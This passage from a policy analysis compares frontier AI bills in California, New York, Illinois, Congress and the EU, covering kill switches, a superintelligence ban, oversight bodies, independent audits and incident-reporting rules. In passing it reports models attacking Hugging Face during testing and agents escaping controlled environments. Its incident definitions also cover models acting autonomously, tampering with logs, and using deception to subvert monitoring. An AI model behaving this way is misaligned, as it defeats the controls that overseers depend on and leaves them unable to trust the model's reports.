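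The bill handles open weights better than SB 1047's first drafts did, because it puts the duty on whoever runs the model as a service. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting a model would need a shutdown switch, but a company that only published the model's weights would not.

But the revenue test could delay the law's coverage of new models. The company must have earned the $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the computing used for training must have cost more than $100 million. If "technology" means a particular model, a model released in September would be outside the law until at least January, however capable it was. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, but the sponsors could fix it more simply by counting the company's revenue from all its AI systems.

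The bill's exclusion of incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" causes a larger problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would reach the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a model that has reached the internet has left that environment. But the attack would probably still fall outside the bill, because "other structured testing" is undefined and an unreleased model has no revenue.

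Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but the copy on his website is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. He had evidently written most of it without the incident in mind, which helps to explain the poor fit.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

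Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. The pause would therefore cover model A from the earlier examples, which no state frontier law covers.

The permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call a system that matches people artificial general intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale, and the new department would have to supervise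 its destruction. Other accounts of the bill use only "exceeds", which would leave more room for existing models. A drafter who wants to ban only future systems should specify the threshold in the bill rather than leave it to a court.

The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two people in the industry who support the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer said he was not speaking for his employer. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time.

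### Whether the 2026 incidents changed positions

The summer's incidents seem to have made supporters more impatient without converting many opponents. Lieu had already written his bill when he argued in August that unauthorised hacks by closed models made it urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). ARI had favoured stricter rules for some time before it endorsed the bill, when MacKenzie cited the Hugging Face attack in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Sanders had called for a pause before the incidents gave him new arguments, but his call for a permanent ban came after them.

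Some better evidence suggests that positions are shifting. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. Lau and colleagues report that in November the business group Leadership Now Project called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53, but the amendments it requested in August did not include a power to stop a model.

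President Trump still opposed restricting superintelligence, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). He seemed to be using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends on 3 January, but it is still in committee. In the next Congress he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, and his party will have the House majority. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support emerging for ideas ranging from kill switches to superintelligence bans. Lieu's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, while the best-known backers of the superintelligence ban are Sanders and House Democrats. If Trump vetoed either bill, overriding him would take 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, 11 more than the Democrats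 will have.

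## Choosing the body that oversees the law

Someone has to receive the reports that a frontier AI law requires, decide what its vaguer phrases mean and take violators to court. A drafter can create an agency for this work, add an office to an existing department, or leave it all to the Attorney General. The choice of body matters less than the powers it is given. The weakest is receiving reports. Rule-making, the authority to issue regulations that bind companies, is stronger. Some overseers can also inspect companies and test their models. The strongest power is licensing, under which a company may not release a model, or perhaps even train one, without the overseer's permission.

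The main texts combine the oversight body and its powers in quite different ways, though people who argue about "a new AI agency" often treat the two as one thing.

| Text | Overseer | Can it write binding rules? | Can it test models? | Must it approve a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | New division under a five-member board | Yes, on coverage | No | No, but an accredited auditor must |
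| SB 1047, August 2024 | Existing agency under a nine-member board | Yes, on coverage and auditors | No | No |
| SB 53 | Three existing bodies | Hardly any | No | No |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Attorney General and homeland security division | No | No | No |
| RAISE, as amended | New office in an existing department | Yes, "as needed" | No express power | No, but large developers must register |
| EU AI Act | Office within the European Commission | Yes, in defined areas | Yes | No |
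| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | New independent body | Not specified | It can audit applicants | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy | Yes, to run the programme | Yes | No, but testing is compulsory |

### How California's division became three agencies

The June 2024 committee version of SB 1047 placed the Frontier Model Division in the Government Operations Agency, which handles much of California's internal administration. A new Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the division. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the governor would have appointed three of the board's five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other two.

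Much of the Division's work would have been clerical or advisory. It would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and published anonymised safety reports. Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer. But the Division could have charged developers enough to cover the reasonable cost of its work, including a fee for each certificate, and from 2027 it could have changed the compute threshold by regulation.

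The bill came closer to licensing than committee staff suggested when they insisted that it did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". They were strictly right, because no official could refuse permission for a release. But from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before using or releasing a model, and the Division would have decided which auditors could issue one. If the Division had been slow to accredit auditors, releases would have been delayed.

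Legislators abolished the Division in August, but its parent, the Government Operations Agency, took over three duties that Calvin lists: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The power over auditors grew, because the agency had to write binding regulations, whereas the Division would have issued guidance that auditors could ignore. The board remained and expanded to nine members, with more expertise in weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and AI safety.

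The change also made more information public. The earlier text would have required developers to send their safety plans and audit reports to the Division. With the Division gone, the August text required developers to publish these documents, with redactions, and send copies to the Attorney General. In July, Anthropic had proposed almost the same change for safety plans, asking legislators to require publication instead of filing. It had also named the Government Operations Agency as the body that should adjust the threshold. These matches are some evidence of the company's influence, although the agency was the Division's parent and so the obvious place to send its duties. Anthropic got much less than it wanted on substance. It had asked for an agency that could only raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models, and had argued that its approach would make new rule-making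 unnecessary.

SB 53 has no board or agency of its own. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The Attorney General sues violators. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature on definitions. DWT's lawyers point out that the law gives no broad rule-making authority to the agency responsible for overseeing it.

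This arrangement costs the state little and avoids the charge that it creates a bureaucracy. Its weakness is that nobody in the state government has to understand the whole subject. The department that recommends changes to the law does not receive the reports that might show why they are needed, and the lawyers who enforce the law are not the people who read the quarterly summaries. How well the law works will depend on whether the three bodies share information, which they are allowed to do.

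### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York added a regulator while otherwise weakening its bill. The RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 created no new office, and developers would have sent their documents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the oversight office among the changes that Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on in December, along with the revenue threshold and the lower penalties. The office therefore came from the governor's rewrite, although she does not seem to have proposed it at first.

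City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the negotiations by offering California's text almost word for word. Talks stalled because she treated this as her best offer and legislators would not accept it. The final deal kept most of California's language but strengthened it in a few places. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, counted the new office among the gains and said it had broader authority than California's equivalent. The statute supports his claim about the office's authority, though he had just lost the ban on unsafe releases and had an interest in presenting the deal as a victory.

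Within a month the governor had made the office one of her own projects. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported on 13 January that she would propose a body to enforce a set of AI regulations. The remit of the body, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), extends to the state's other AI and digital technology laws, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

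The amended act lets the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement it "as needed". The law requires a developer's framework to describe its safety measures in detail, and the department could probably issue a rule defining how much detail is enough. It might require a company to state how many hours outside testers spent with a model. It probably could not ban risky releases by regulation, because the legislature deleted that ban from the statute and a court would likely question the department's authority to restore it.

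DIGIT will also receive the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as well as incident reports, including those from the public. It can pass incident reports to other agencies. From 2028 it must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may recommend changes to the law. Large developers must register, but registration is not a licence in the sense used here, because the form has no question about whether the model is safe.

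Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* reported that the office would "assess" large developers, which could mean evaluating them or charging them money. The amended act clearly provides for the charges, which it calls assessments, but DWT's detailed summary of the act mentions no power to test a company's models.

Each large developer pays a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the act, for computer systems and a team to monitor compliance. It adds that the state had not said how many people would eventually work at the office. No second account confirms the figure, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

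Staffing has been slow. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of Marc Gilman as a deputy director of DIGIT on 21 September, just over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman, a technology lawyer, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Department of Financial Services staff with experience of cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months.

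DIGIT can fine developers only for registration and payment failures. A separate AI enforcement unit will handle most of the litigation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced the unit on 17 November and that it was still hiring. The unit will also pursue chatbot operators and other businesses whose use of AI may break state law, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. It will therefore have to divide its time between those cases and frontier developers.

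There are reasons to put the office inside a financial regulator, though the choice looks odd. The department has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade, and DWT's lawyers expect it may seek a similar leading role in AI. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) adds that states could use an existing financial-regulatory platform to exchange confidential safety reports securely. That would help California and Illinois, whose laws cover many of the same companies.

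### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and began work in 2024. It is not a separate legal entity, and the Commission formally decides whether to fine a company or restrict a model. By the Commission's count, the Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some worked on the safety of general-purpose models.

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts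 to do the testing. A provider that refuses access can be fined. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Under the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the compute threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't need a licence or other approval to release the model.

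If a company skipped a promised biology test, as in the earlier example, California's Attorney General would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower, a journalist or an inconsistency between the company's published documents. New York's DIGIT would start with much the same documents, though it could write a rule requiring developers to list each promised test and the date it was completed. The AI Office could demand the test records and, if they were missing or unconvincing, have biologists test the model. It would still need a reason to investigate that company and enough staff to do the work.

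### Licensing and testing proposals in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a federal AI law. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

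Parts of the industry supported licensing in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he favored creating an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing at another hearing in September. IBM's representative at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead. But in May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous.

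Later proposals put oversight in existing departments. In December 2024 five senators, led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney, introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Department of Commerce. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a new proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material on request, including code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and the programme would end after seven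 years unless Congress renewed it.

Unlike the 2023 framework, the 2025 bill makes testing a condition of release but sets no result that a model has to achieve. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed alarmingly in testing, and the government's main recourse would be to publicise the problem or pass another law. Choosing the Department of Energy answers a common objection to new agencies, because its national laboratories already employ nuclear weapons scientists and can run classified tests.

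Of the 2026 proposals, the FRONTIER Act would also use the Department of Commerce, while Sanders and Casar's ban would need a new department.

None of these proposals has become law, but that is weak evidence against their agencies or licences, because Congress has not passed any frontier AI law, including bills that ask for little more than disclosure. The 2023 framework was never a bill, and the Romney bill arrived too late for a serious hearing. The 2025 bill faced unfriendly leadership in both the White House and the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, had introduced a bill earlier that month to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Opposition to licensing surely made these proposals harder to pass, but no amendment or recorded vote shows how much.

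### The four main objections

Anthropic complained in a July 2024 letter that the Frontier Model Division's mandate was "broad yet vague", and that the Division might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies, depending on its opinions or political agenda. This criticism was fair for the Division's power to issue guidance, but less fair for its other tasks, which the bill listed individually. New York's power to make rules "as needed" is vaguer than most of what California proposed. A narrow statute is the best protection against a vague mandate, because regulators can only add detail to duties that legislators have created.

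The same letter objected that state agencies had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. That was true in 2024 and is still mostly true. But under almost any law, someone without that experience will have to judge these companies. Under Anthropic's deterrence model it would be a court, and a jury would know less than a specialist office that had read every developer's reports for several years. The lack of experience is therefore a better reason to hire experts than to have no regulator.

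New York is trying to get the expertise from a university. In November it opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute and can use the state's Empire AI computing system. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which rules out unreleased models. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in tests of such models, so a team without access to them would have been unlikely to foresee the danger.

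The third objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A few rich developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so any regulator will probably recruit from them and may lose staff to them. California's five-member board reserved one seat for the AI industry. Blumenthal and Hawley's conflict-of-interest rules were meant to reduce this risk, but strict rules also shrink the pool of qualified candidates.

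Another worry is that established companies will use licensing to keep out competitors. Many critics suspected Altman of wanting this when he called for licensing in 2023. A company that already has lawyers, testers and a good relationship with the regulator can obtain a licence more easily than a new rival. Exempting smaller companies would help, but the scheme would then miss any dangerous models they build.

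Company funding can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees, although New York's developers cannot threaten to withhold money that the law requires them to pay. Banks have long paid for their own supervision in a similar way. Because so few developers share the cost, the others would pay noticeably more if one left New York, and DIGIT might hesitate to provoke a developer into leaving.

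The last objection is cost, part of the "overhead" that Calvin gave as the reason for removing the Frontier Model Division. The cost is small for the largest developers. If six companies divided New York's reported $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.7 million, which is more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation. The $20 billion developer in the earlier examples earns $1.7 million in about 45 minutes, while a company with $600 million in revenue would be paying 0.3% of it. Companies might reasonably worry more about the time their staff would spend answering an active regulator's questions, which does not appear in any budget.

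### Whether opponents defeated the bodies or their powers

Opponents got rid of the Division in August 2024, but most of its important powers passed to its parent agency, and the power over auditors became stronger. Opposition may not explain the board's expansion, because Senator Wiener had already promised the committee in June that he would work further on the board's structure and responsibilities.

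In September 2025 they defeated the Attorney General's power to update SB 53's definitions by rule, even though the bill created no new regulator. Their opposition does not explain why the nine-member board disappeared, because the board was not in SB 53 as introduced. Wiener may have dropped it after the veto to make the new bill easier for Newsom to sign, though his veto message had not criticised the board. Without audits or state-set standards, the board would also have had much less to do.

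New York does not fit either account. It enacted a new office, a general rule-making power and compulsory funding by the companies, even though technology firms were lobbying hard that year and the governor was weakening much of the bill. Tech:NYC (2026), which represents technology companies in the city, called the proposal for DIGIT "a forward-thinking move" that would provide a clear and consistent framework. Its approval makes it hard to maintain that the industry opposes every new regulator. However, the group was responding to a speech two months before the amendments became law, and one local group's view does not show what the large AI developers thought.

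Companies may object less to a regulator when the law it administers is mild. California's Frontier Model Division would have helped administer a duty to prevent catastrophes, a ban on risky releases and fines that rose with the cost of training. DIGIT administers disclosure duties that most large developers say they already meet, so an office that explains what to file may save them trouble. If this is right, the opposition to the Division was partly opposition to the rest of SB 1047. Anthropic's letter supports this reading. In it, the company argued that the Division would be unnecessary once legislators had limited enforcement before harm occurred.

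Opponents never had to remove licensing from a state frontier bill, because none of the California or New York texts would have made a release depend on an official's approval. Californian staff treated the word "licensing" as an accusation to deny. The sponsors may have left it out because they expected it to fail, or because they thought it unwise. Opponents may have won the argument over licensing before anyone wrote a bill, but the public record cannot show whether they did. If the Senate negotiators publish a text that includes a power to block models, legislators would face the question more directly.

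## Requiring independent audits

An independent audit requirement makes an AI developer hire an outside firm to examine its records and report whether it has obeyed the law or followed its own safety framework. A state can use audits instead of inspecting developers itself. Versions of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act included audits, but none of those requirements became law. Illinois then enacted one in July 2026 with almost no votes against it.

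### What an auditor would check

"Audit" can mean testing the model itself, for instance by asking it for help with a pathogen, or reading documents and interviewing staff to check whether the company met its obligations. Illinois requires only the second kind, a compliance audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, limits the audit to one section of the law, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models and avoid false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them.

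The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules. The report must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

Suppose the company in the earlier examples promises in its framework that outside experts will run a biology test, skips the test, and releases its model in March 2028. The auditor asks for the results, finds none, and records a material deviation. If the company receives the report in December, it has 30 days to publish it, so the public may learn about the missing test about ten months after the release. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. In California, the same omission might never become known. But skipping a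 test that the framework never mentioned would not count as a deviation in either state.

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required developers to obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. In Illinois, a developer can keep releasing models even after a highly critical audit report.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

SB 1047 also had the clearest rule on who may audit, because it gave the state power over auditors. Newsom vetoed the bill.

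New York legislators dropped the yearly audit requirement from the RAISE Act months before Governor Hochul rewrote the bill, so her changes did not cause the deletion. The bill's texts from March and June 2025 do not show who asked for the deletion.

California's second attempt was more cautious. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The committee presented the audits as a way to follow the expert group's advice on third-party assessment. It delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

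Legislators removed the audit requirement in September, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among the concessions, so it is a well-documented case of effective opposition. The expert report favoured outside assessment, so it cannot explain the removal.

SB 53 also lost some disclosure requirements about outside testing. The July text would have required developers to disclose how much time outside assessors had with a model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could say. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so readers may not learn how long the evaluators had or how they were restricted.

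### What Illinois conceded

Opponents of SB 315 had only 16 days between the filing of its frontier AI text and the last substantive vote. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". On 11 May 2026 its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with a frontier AI bill. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

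Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the 11 May text, required auditors to follow "best practices" but set no qualifications for them. At a committee hearing on 13 May, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Six days later, Edly-Allen filed a second amendment that rewrote the audit clause, and the new version became law almost unchanged.

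| Question | Text of 11 May 2026 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| When do audits begin? | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who may do one? | Any third party | A third party with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts |
| Against what standard? | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Can auditor and developer have financial ties? | No rule | Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result |
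| What can the auditor see? | Unredacted material, as necessary | All material reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| What must the report cover? | Any identified non-compliance | Substantial compliance and material deviations |
| What can the state see on request? | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons |

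In both versions, a company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start date has 90 days before the duty applies.

The rules on competence and financial ties made the audit stricter, but the other changes mostly favoured developers. The change to what the state can see deserves more attention. Under the May text, officials could ask for a nearly complete copy of the report. The enacted law requires the developer to send them a redacted copy and lets them request access to a copy with the same kinds of redactions, which adds very little. The Attorney General could probably get the full report in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue, and the best evidence might be redacted.

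Schweikert reports that the amendments followed requests from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who requested which change. The competence rule directly answers Curran's complaint, so he probably prompted it. The vote sheet in Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026) shows that he voted for the new version in committee on 20 May, and he later became a co-sponsor. But the committee had also approved the earlier version by 13 to 0, so the amendments may not have won any votes there.

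The delay made the law's dates slightly inconsistent. Large developers do not have to write a framework until January 2028, when the audits also begin, but from January 2027, when the law takes effect, their transparency reports must summarise risk assessments made under that framework. Companies that already have a framework for California can use it. The law also requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company might hire an auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029. A drafter could prevent this by setting a date for the first report.

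### The objections and the replies

Trade associations continued to oppose the bill after the amendments. On 26 May, Amy Bos of the trade association NetChoice told a House committee that companies could not comply with auditing standards that did not exist. She asked legislators to delete the audit requirement or commission a study first (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*). She also objected to a ban on unreasonably risky releases and a child-safety rule, but neither was in the text the Senate had passed, so she may have adapted her testimony from a response to another bill.

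She is partly right about standards, because no profession has agreed on how to audit a frontier developer's safety work. But accountants already have general standards for checking non-financial claims, including rules on evidence and independence, and the developer's framework supplies most of what the auditor must check. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without answering a deep scientific question. Illinois is also not the first to require outsiders to check how a technology company handles risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new rule with audit duties in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

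Auditing becomes difficult again when a company's framework is vague, because the auditor has little to check the company against. Audits therefore give companies another reason to promise little. TechNet, another trade group, said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", which seems correct for vague frameworks.

The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly Allen on SB 315* raised a separate objection, that there were too few qualified auditing firms to meet the demand. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that House legal staff and a working group of legislators had looked into this and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as international accounting firms that could do the work.

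The Illinois law requires one audit a year for each large developer, however many models it has. Neither side said how many audits that would mean, but the demand is easy to overestimate by counting models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the compute threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If ten companies qualify, though, Illinois needs only ten audits a year. A few competent firms could manage that, although a bad one might be hard to replace with so few to choose from.

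CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, proposed that Illinois follow Virginia and Connecticut by first studying whether independent verification was feasible. Virginia's study covers the available standards and metrics, the cost to the state, and whether to license the verifiers. Studying first is reasonable if the market for audits will develop without a mandate. But if auditing firms are waiting for a legal requirement before they invest in the skills, a study could find too few auditors because nobody has to hire one. A requirement with a set start date handles that problem better, provided the date is far enough away.

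Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signature and the first audits, but did not say who decides whether an auditor is competent. The law names no accrediting body and gives the emergency management agency, which administers it, no express power to write auditing standards. The competence clause is also worded so loosely that an accounting firm could claim the necessary experience because it once hired a frontier safety expert for a different job, even if no such expert worked on the audit.

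Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. The law lets a developer forbid auditors from copying documents or taking notes, and require them to work on its premises. It also exempts any auditors' working papers that reach the state from public records requests. These protections may be too strong, since an auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

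The opposite worry is that auditors will be too lenient, because the developer chooses and pays them. The ban on financial interests rules out an auditor that owns shares in its client, but the law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The law also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. SB 1047 would have fined reckless auditors, but the Illinois penalties apply only to developers. To make auditors more independent, a legislature could have the state assign them and bill the developers, much as New York already bills developers for its oversight office.

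Start-ups objected too. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold currently exempts these firms. Kudon replied that $500 million would soon be "not that much money" in AI. Even so, a company with that much revenue will be able to afford a lawyer.

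After the bill passed, NetChoice asked Governor JB Pritzker to consider a narrower option than a full veto in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026). He could strike out only the audit clause, using an Illinois governor's power to return a bill with specific changes for the legislature to accept or reject. Pritzker signed the bill unchanged on 6 July.

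### What changed between 2025 and 2026

A longer delay cannot explain why audits survived in Illinois, since California had offered companies until 2030 and its legislators still removed the duty.

The summer's incidents cannot explain it either, because legislators passed SB 315 in May and Pritzker signed it fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Didech did cite earlier events: an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly.

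Company support changed more clearly. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but endorsed SB 315 and testified for it. Anthropic supported both bills. Its chief executive had complained about SB 1047's auditing provisions in 2024, but supporting SB 315 may not have been a change of mind. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a duty of care set by the state, while auditors under the Illinois bill mainly check a company's own plan. TechNet and CCIA, which had opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, also opposed SB 315's audits. With the two best-known developers in favour, legislators could more easily discount warnings that developers could not obey the law.

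OpenAI said it wanted the states to converge on a national standard. That explains its support for the bill as a whole better than its support for the audit, the main respect in which Illinois departed from the other states. Kudon made this point in committee, saying that the clause broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. (WTOP News reports that New York requires a single one, which seems to be a mistake.)

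The Illinois bill also faced a different legislature and governor. In 2025, Wiener needed the signature of California's governor, who had vetoed his previous bill and whose state is home to many of the companies concerned. Illinois had less to lose if developers left. Its law also applies to developers outside the state whose models are available there, so they could not avoid it by moving to a friendlier state, as Bos warned they would try to do. By 2026, California also required large developers to publish frameworks, which an auditor could check. OpenAI's support and the change of state probably both mattered, but one successful bill is not enough to separate their effects.

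California returned to AI audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits that state law required. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI systems whose developers volunteered. Neither version would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois requires frontier audits but does not register auditors. The summer's incidents may have helped the California bills, but both had been introduced more than a year earlier.

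The FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, also provides for audits. Illinois legislators had prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with SB 315 by following designated federal rules instead. The 19 May amendment allows this only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

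## Writing the incident-reporting rule

An incident-reporting rule makes a developer tell the government when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that developers might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious incidents. A drafter has to decide what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report and who else may read it.

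The definition of an incident has probably mattered more than the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in some state laws and 15 days in others. Comparisons of the laws tend to mention the deadline first and give the definition less attention.

### From increased risk to actual injury

The June 2024 text of SB 1047, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, did not require anyone to have been hurt. An incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

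- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or get out by accident
- technical or administrative controls fail critically
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm

New York's RAISE Act had a similar trigger when both houses passed it in June 2025. The San Francisco Public Press quotes its requirement of "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which differs slightly from SB 1047's wording. Stealing a model's weights increases the risk of a catastrophe, whereas a model that tampers with its own logs may only reveal a risk that was already there. Read strictly, SB 1047 covered the theft more clearly than the tampering, while New York's wording covered both.

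California's SB 53 also lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", but they are much narrower:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage)
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
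- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring

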